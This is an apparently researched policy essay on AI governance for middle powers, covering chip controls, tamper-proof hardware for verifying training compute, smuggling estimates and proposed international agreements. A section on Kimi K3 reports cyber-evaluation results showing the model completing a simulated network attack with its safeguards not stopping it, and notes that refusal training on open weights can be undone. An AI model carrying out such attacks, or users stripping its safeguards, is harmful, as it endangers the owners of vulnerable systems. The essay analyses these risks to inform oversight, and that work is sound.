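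*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chips with nuclear equipment. Each good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. International rules could therefore focus on the five to ten biggest AI companies. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national safety rules, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let only compliant countries import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks.

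The proposal assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most chips. Belfield accepts that it would be much less useful if developers learned to train such models with far less compute or across many scattered sites.

### How a hardware guarantee would work

A registry can establish who has a chip but not what the chip is computing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose security hardware that would let one state check another's claims about AI training without learning its secrets. Suppose two states agree to train no model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The check would work like this:

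1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor.
2. During training, each guarantee processor counts the operations its AI chip performs.
3. The guarantee processors in a cluster exchange encrypted messages and add up their counts. They then sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁷ operations, using a secret key stored inside the enclosure.
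4. The other state checks the signature. It learns that the model is under the limit, but not the exact count or how the model works.
5. If anyone opens an enclosure, a separate circuit erases the key, so the device can no longer sign statements. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip.
6. Every few months the guarantee processor must install an approved software update, or it stops the AI chip from working.

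States could use the devices only for verification and punish violations by other means, such as sanctions. They could also load rules that the devices enforce automatically, for example by stopping a training run at the limit. Several governments would have to sign any change to those rules.

The hardware cannot detect a user's purpose, because finding a software flaw takes the same computation whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Petrie and colleagues also expected the full system to take years to develop, though early versions could combine security features that Nvidia already sells with seals, sensors and cameras. They hoped that American export controls would create demand for such features, and cited the now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required strict protection of model weights in some Tier 2 data centres from 2026.

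### What the scheme assumes about chipmakers

Hardware-enabled guarantees are only as trustworthy as the factories that make the devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes stationing representatives of each major bloc in the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory hid 1,000 compromised devices in its output, the sample would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Inspectors would also visit data centres and other chip factories to look for unregistered AI chips. A census would cover chips made before the scheme began, and gaming chips could probably be exempt.

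All this requires the cooperation of the states that can make AI chips. A state with its own factories could leave by making chips without guarantee processors, even if its existing devices still enforced the agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie think that such an exit would be gradual enough for others to react. In their simple model, an agreement is stable under three conditions:

- other states detect cheating early enough that the cheater has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the AI race;
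- participants think uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe;
- they do not value winning much more than keeping the existing balance of power, with the limit at about one and a half times.

These thresholds come from assumed payoffs, so they illustrate the reasoning and do not predict what governments would do.

The scheme could include Chinese chips. The two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. But China would have to admit foreign inspectors to its factories, and it would expect the same access to the factories that make American-designed chips.

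### Where each national response would fall

| Computing power | Place in a verification scheme |
|---|---|
| American chips in the Gulf | Easiest to include, because they are in a few large, known sites |
| Subsidised chips in India | Possible to include, but spread among 14 suppliers |
| A future Indian GPU | Depends on access to the foreign factory that makes it |
| Huawei chips in Malaysia | Malaysia could admit inspectors to the data centre, but only China could open the factory |
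| Smuggled chips | Outside, unless investigators find them |

The Gulf's bargain with Washington helps verification more than the other responses do, because American companies operate most of the sites and G42 already has to report on its chips. But the current terms mostly concern who uses the chips, and a safety agreement would also require checking what models the chips are used to train. China would be unlikely to accept an American operator's word for that, so international inspectors would still need access.

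Israel's supercomputer would be easy to inspect, but the proposed American site in the Negev might not be, if it had the security of a military base. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a facility could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short signed statements that it had complied.

Chips can disappear from official records even in a country with no domestic chipmaker, such as Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A registry would reveal such gaps sooner but would not recover the chips.

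### How much compute is beyond American control

Nobody publishes a direct count of the world's AI computing power or of China's legal and domestic supply, but both can be roughly estimated from other figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. It also found that the chips in publicly alleged smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equalled about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million.

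| China's AI compute, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | about 1.2 million | 5–6% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 3% |
| Total | about 1.9 million | 8–9% |

The estimate for smuggling ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put China's total between 7 and 13 per cent. Epoch AI separately estimated from customs records that about 10 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States, which leaves about 18 per cent elsewhere. So roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute is beyond the practical reach of American licensing, though that figure includes legally imported chips that Washington could have blocked.

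These totals leave out some Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks only one Chinese maker, Huawei, which Epoch AI estimates produced 800,000 chips in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives 1.65 million for all Chinese makers. The two counts may define an AI chip differently, but companies other than Huawei could make about half of China's AI chips.

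Not all of the other nine-tenths is under licence either. Chips inside the United States need no export licence, and many buyers abroad are exempt. The US government could extend its controls to most of the foreign chips because they rely on American technology. But an export licence restricts who may have a chip and does not normally require safety tests for the models the buyer trains.

A tenth of the world's compute is also enough to train a powerful model. If one developer could use a tenth of China's total, or about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and run the chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed, it could match the estimated compute used to train Grok 4 in about 11 weeks. This is harder because China's chips are scattered among many owners. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI.

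Huawei's chip output may grow even as it shrinks relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output will be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, compared with just under 4 per cent this year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold worldwide has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If Nvidia's output grows at that pace, 1 per cent of it in 2028 would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

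### Open-weight models and the test of Kimi K3

Chip controls can affect who trains the next powerful model, but they do little about one whose weights are already public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that a developer can monitor a closed model's users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options, and users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. UK AISI also recognises the benefits of open weights, including private hosting and safety research that needs direct access to a model.

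Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the joint assessment mentioned earlier, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. It describes two tests of the model's hacking abilities. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. "The Last Ones" is the simulated company network, which has about 20 computers. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

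| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if directed to and given initial network access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Before this, only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed the network test.

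The institutes called the results preliminary and ran only selected tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Its overall hacking score is less certain than other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and deliberately included a route for an attacker. The closed models also ran without their usual safeguards.

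Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders who have the best closed model have time to look for flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It also found that an attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

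Safety policy therefore conflicts with the cheapest protection a middle power has against losing access, which is to download a model. Once a model has been downloaded, nobody can withdraw it from a ministry or a criminal. The flexHEG proposal describes a possible solution called controlled deployment, in which a developer would send another state an encrypted copy of a model that runs only on approved devices in that state's own data centres. The state could use the model privately and permanently, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

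That would give a government most of what it wants from an open model and answer the objection that American developers will not hand over their weights. But the hardware would have to withstand attack by a government that physically possesses it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that breaking into a single device might be enough to steal the model.

### Whether concentrated supply makes safety easier

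Belfield favors concentration partly because an agreement among a few companies and their governments is easier to reach and check than one among dozens. Another reason is that if the best chips are scarce and come from a few suppliers, those suppliers can make safety rules a condition of access. By this reasoning, tight access tiers help by keeping powerful computing in few hands, and a second source of chips weakens any future agreement.

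One counterargument is that excluding buyers gives them a reason to pay for an alternative source. Once that source can meet their needs, the original suppliers lose these customers and their influence over safety. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei could spend some of that money on developing better chips and later export them without American conditions.

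This reply's strength depends on which products the controls cover. Refusing to sell finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while refusing to sell chipmaking machines and memory limits what Huawei can supply. So far, the limits on machines and memory have kept the chip controls from creating a strong competitor. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping the controls because Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. That supports continued limits on equipment, but it is little help in deciding whether middle powers should face limits on chips.

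The argument for concentration also depends on suppliers using their position for safety. The US government has mostly used its position to keep chips from China and to obtain investment. A country that has already given up Chinese equipment and paid for American data centres may be less willing to accept further conditions.

### Whether restrictions sped up the alternatives

The best evidence that US chip controls pushed China toward alternatives comes from 2025. In April the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia's official exports to China paused, and Huawei overtook it as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Scarcity also led Chinese companies to find more efficient ways to run models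 on the chips they had, as SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes.

But Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. The United States agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 there, and Beijing again steered buyers towards domestic chips. Some of Huawei's growth therefore came from Chinese policy while American policy was loosening. Beijing may have acted partly because earlier American controls had shown the danger of depending on Nvidia, so the effects of the two countries' policies are hard to separate.

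China's ambition in AI is also older than the chip controls. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* traces it to a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, backed by large state investment funds. Worldwide demand for AI chips would have helped Huawei even without the controls.

Restrictions have had less effect on how Chinese developers train models. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. For *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Hugging Face examined the 4,000 most-downloaded open-weight models in May 2026. The only notable Chinese developer it could identify as using Huawei's Ascend chips was Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Many developers do not disclose their hardware, so others may also have used Ascend chips.

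The evidence that restrictions created a rival chip supplier for middle powers is weak. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Malaysia's interest in Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that this could change, but so far almost all the money that has built up Huawei's chip business has come from China. The tiers did not create open-weight models either, since developers in the United States and the UAE were already publishing them in 2023.

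## Whether middle powers will take part in AI safety agreements

An AI safety agreement would require a middle power to accept constraints, such as inspections of its data centres or limits on the models developers may train there. In return, the country would expect access to advanced AI and some protection from the dangers of other countries' models. It has reason to sign if these benefits, minus the burden of the constraints, are worth more than its best alternative, which might be an open-weight model, Chinese chips or a private deal with Washington.

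### The bargain in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose access to the best models is worth 100 points a year to a government, the security added by an agreement is worth 10, and the agreement's limits subtract 20. Outside the agreement, the government could run open models on its own servers, which is worth 50. If there is a 90 per cent chance that suppliers will keep their promise of access, joining is worth 80 (90 + 10 − 20) and the government signs. If the chance falls to 50 per cent, joining is worth only 40 and it refuses. It also refuses if the chance stays at 90 per cent but open models improve until running them is worth 85.

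This assumes that members give up their fallback, for example because the agreement bans powerful open-weight models. If they may keep it, they lose less from a broken promise. At 50 per cent reliability, a member has an even chance of 100 or 50 points, which averages 75. Subtracting the net loss of 10 leaves 65, so the government signs despite the weak promise.

| Value of the fallback | Lowest reliability at which joining pays, if members give up the fallback | The same, if members keep it |
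|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 60% | 20% |
| 85 | 95% | 67% |

The security gain in this example is small because the United States and China accept no limits. If they did, the gain might be worth 40 instead of 10, and the government would sign in return for a promise with a 50 per cent chance of being kept, even if it had to give up its fallback.

A government may also misjudge what access is worth. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* argued in 2025 that most middle powers underestimated AI too much to make lasting concessions for access to it. In the example, a government that values access at 60 instead of 100 refuses even a 90 per cent promise. Leicht's claim has been less true since the June 2026 suspension, but the suspension also gave governments a reason to doubt any American promise.

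Limits would affect some countries much more than others. A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would hardly affect Sarvam in India, whose planned trillion-parameter model might need about 1/300 of that. The Gulf states could lose more, because American companies renting their data centers may want to train frontier models there. Malaysia could lose Chinese customers who refuse inspection, and Israel would worry about inspectors near its military systems.

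### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. Belfield applies this idea to AI, proposing an international agency that would share the benefits of AI and promote research as well as monitor safety.

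The UAE has already made a stricter version of the bargain. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material, and gained access to American nuclear technology. It kept the right to seek new terms if a neighbour got a better deal. India and Israel, also compared here, have spent decades outside the main treaty that exchanges access for restraint. India considered the treaty discriminatory because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and built its own. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian technology anyway, after it promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, so it eventually got much of the access without giving up its weapons.

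The comparison between nuclear power and AI fails in at least two ways. Inspectors can allow a power reactor while forbidding enrichment to weapons grade, but an AI model that can repair a ministry's software can also attack someone else's. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model within hours, whereas a reactor can keep running for years after its supplier and buyer fall out, if the buyer can find fuel.

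Middle powers would also gain less security from each other's promises on AI than they did from promises on nuclear weapons. Brazil became safer when Argentina gave up the option of a bomb, but it gains little if Malaysia promises not to train a frontier model that Malaysia could not afford, because most of the danger comes from American and Chinese developers. The nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament, though they have kept that promise poorly. Neither the United States nor China has promised other states that it will limit its most powerful models.

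Conditions on access also work better when they look impartial. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that members of the multilateral export-control regimes agree on controls for shared security reasons and without singling out countries. It warns that controls aimed at particular states or at strategic advantage undermine the legitimacy of all export controls. The American chip rules favour American-owned buyers, so another government could reasonably suspect that a "safety" condition had a commercial purpose.

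### What governments have signed so far

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Within a day of its close, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the summit declaration. They included China and the United States, although the United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. They supported a voluntary charter for widening access to AI resources and a shared collection of safety tools and tests. They did not agree to limit any model, test models or supply chips. The declaration requires almost nothing of a government, so signing it is weak evidence that a government would accept a binding agreement.

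Middle powers have also supported two United Nations bodies. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created them in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and report on the evidence without recommending policies. The other is an annual dialogue between governments, with its first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Most governments evidently want a say in how AI is governed, but these bodies cannot give them a say over what American developers do.

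The work closest to enforcement takes place in an international network of government institutes that test AI. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have tested models together to learn whether institutes working in different languages get comparable results. The Gulf states, India, Israel, Brazil and Malaysia were not founders, although India has since set up its own institute. The network has replaced the word "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

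### What they have put into law

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what these governments require at home. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and the European Union for rules on general-purpose AI, the broad class that includes frontier models. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions with ways to detect breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. They read the original texts, recorded the absence of a rule as a finding, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

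Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six were binding. Two of those six applied to the companies that build models, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's, though the paper's abstract counts only the EU's. In 90 of the 136 testing provisions, the organisation could assess itself.

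Few of the prohibitions covered the greatest potential harms, such as models that help with weapons of mass destruction or escape control, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans included no way to detect a breach. Governments also described the same danger in incompatible ways. On loss of control, for example, the UAE's ethics principles concern machines that hurt or deceive people on their own, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. Negotiators would have to start almost from scratch to turn these into a common limit.

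| Country | Examples of what the study found | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Central bank guidance on outside security reviews of financial firms' AI suppliers | No duty to report serious incidents |
| India | Guidelines on testing, and proposals for independent audits in finance | Safety institute has no enforcement powers |
| Israel | Prohibitions worded as advice | No duty to assess large-scale risks |
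| Brazil | Binding rules for courts' own AI and for synthetic election material | General AI bill not yet passed |

The researchers chose their sample for variety and do not consider it representative. It leaves out Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They also left out defence and national security, where Israel, India and the UAE may have unpublished rules. They studied texts rather than practice, though a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

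Even so, the study helps to explain the lack of binding rules. These governments have hundreds of provisions, most of them voluntary. They would have few of any kind if they were simply unaware of the problem. Their mostly voluntary approach fits states that expect to gain little by imposing duties on foreign developers who could withhold their products.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

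Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best known of the others, has no legal right to see any model, so it tests what companies choose to submit.

Early access matters because before release a developer can still improve safeguards, delay the release or warn the owners of vulnerable software. After release, attackers can use the model while testers are still working. For an open-weight model, early access is the only chance to prevent harm. Testers also need versions without the usual safeguards, or they will measure how well the model refuses rather than what it can do. Belfield expects proper tests to require special access, perhaps to the weights.

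In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

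Security concerns could plausibly justify a short delay, since a model that finds new flaws in American networks is more dangerous when more people can use it. But Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, and its institute had tested earlier models from both companies before release. The request also left the US government as the only one able to check claims about the newest American models.

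The US government reversed course within three weeks, and developers can again share models with the institute before release, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had commented. British lobbying may have helped, but the US government was also softening its general position, and its AI task force had just told developers to report security incidents.

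The episode matters for future agreements because a state that accepts limits will want its own experts, or others it trusts, to check that other states are complying. If one government can stop those checks with an informal request to two companies, a promise of testing access has to bind that government as well as the companies.

### A coalition to halt superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal would have middle powers themselves try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti published it in 2025 for two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. They do not assume that the United States or China will cooperate at first.

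Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, all members would respond together, moving from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. As more countries joined, staying out would become more expensive, until each superpower would rather join than be the last one isolated.

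India and the European Union together would just meet both thresholds. Without India, the population threshold is much harder to reach, and even the EU, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Japan together would fall short. But India recently moved closer to the United States by joining Pax Silica, and import restrictions could cut its software firms off from the American models they use. The thresholds also don't count control over chip production, which might be the coalition's strongest leverage. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have a small share of the world's population but could do more to stop chip production than all the other members combined.

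Early members of the coalition would give up reliable access to advanced AI immediately, but their security would improve only if the coalition grew large enough to change American and Chinese behaviour. Each government would therefore have a reason to wait for others to join first. The United States could also tempt members to leave, as it could with pooled AI projects. Supporters of the plan suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but these would make governments more reluctant to join.

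*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a rival design, in which the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. States with significant power or leverage over AI might join the council later, but it would stay small so that it could act quickly. Middle powers would have less say than in their own coalition but much more security, because the agreement would bind the two countries that build the most dangerous systems from the start.

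Rivals might join an AI safety agreement if they saw a common threat. *The Coalition*, by MIRI, an American research organisation that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, compares the threat from AI with Nazi Germany, which brought Britain and the Soviet Union together. But such alliances can form late, as those two countries became allies only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, nearly two years into the war. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may be politically possible only after a crisis.

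### British-led coordination and safety terms in access deals

Less drastic proposals would build on work that governments already do. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), other governments became interested after the British institute tested Claude Mythos, and Britain planned to publish advice in July on evaluating models.

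Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) urged Britain to build "coalitions of the willing" on several issues, including during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Chatham House took up the same question for AI in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In December, the think tank's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposed using the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but accepted that Britain needs the United States and China to take part.

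Britain has expertise to offer, and shared testing would let its partners learn which models are dangerous at little cost, without each having to build a large institute. The weakness of shared testing became clear in September, when the countries relying on it would all have lost early access to the same models at once.

Governments could also write safety terms into their deals to obtain chips and models. A buyer might agree to report serious incidents, register large training runs and admit inspectors. The seller's government might promise to give notice before cutting off a model and to give the buyer's testers early access. Chatham House has advised states that align with a superpower to put the terms into bilateral agreements where possible and to keep a way out. The published terms of the Gulf deals mostly concern China rather than safety.

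This approach needs no coalition, and a state can join as soon as the terms suit it. But it places duties mainly on buyers, while most of the danger comes from developers in the seller's country. The United States would also decide whether its customers had complied. A multilateral agency like the one Belfield proposes would be fairer, though much slower to create.

Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to keep their economic and military leverage for now by building factories, robots and semiconductors. It advises them to use that leverage later to secure an assurance that American superintelligence will refuse to "crush" them. Access alone would not remove this danger, since a state could have excellent AI services and still be vulnerable to whoever controls the strongest system. Nobody yet knows how to verify such an assurance in a model that its developer can retrain.

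### Leicht's criticism

Anton Leicht thinks most attempts to influence American AI development from abroad are a mistake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that foreign rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, because technical officials could agree on them quietly and companies would adapt before anyone objected. AI is now too prominent for that. If a European requirement became a real burden, a developer could ask Washington to intervene. He sees no way an American government would let other countries decide its AI policy.

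He calls the Conjecture and ControlAI plan "admirably honest" about how much pressure it would take, and considers the plan impossible because it would take so much. Members would risk everything against a former ally, with no way to back down and large rewards for whoever defected first.

Leicht also thinks the attempts do harm, because American politicians come to see safety as a foreign project and governments elsewhere stop trusting advisers who want them to use their limited influence on a global mission. He would rather have safety advocates help middle powers defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, protect workers' incomes and avoid conflicts. He told 80,000 Hours that, by default, countries without frontier developers "capture all the risk" and few of the benefits.

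Schwab and colleagues think middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that constrain frontier developers, but can develop what a treaty would need, such as incident reporting and common definitions, before anyone agrees on what to forbid. They also cite a dispute about whether European rules change what companies do elsewhere. Companies can cheaply give European customers extra paperwork without changing anything elsewhere. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly concerns the model itself, and maintaining a separate model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code may apply it everywhere.

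Their own results partly support Leicht, since almost no government outside the EU has put a binding duty on developers. His argument is strongest against plans to coerce the United States and weaker against an agreement that Washington joins for its own reasons. It hardly applies to testing and incident reporting, which help a government protect its own hospitals and power grids whether or not they change what developers in California do. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers do better when they work together.

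Leicht thinks middle powers that pursued their own interests successfully might become strong enough to influence AI development again. He also warns that states which fall far behind might try to stop AI development by withholding chipmaking equipment, even if doing so would be ruinous for them. A bargain that gave them a dependable share of the benefits would reduce that danger, so Washington has a reason to offer one.

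Whether middle powers take part will probably depend on what an agreement covers. The Carnegie Endowment expects their different interests and values to produce a shifting set of smaller initiatives instead of a united front. So far, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea look most likely to join an agreement on testing, because they already have AI safety institutes and belong to the international network of those institutes. India and the Gulf states would probably want guaranteed access to chips or models in return for accepting inspections. All of these countries would be less willing to accept a limit on training unless it also applied to the United States and China.
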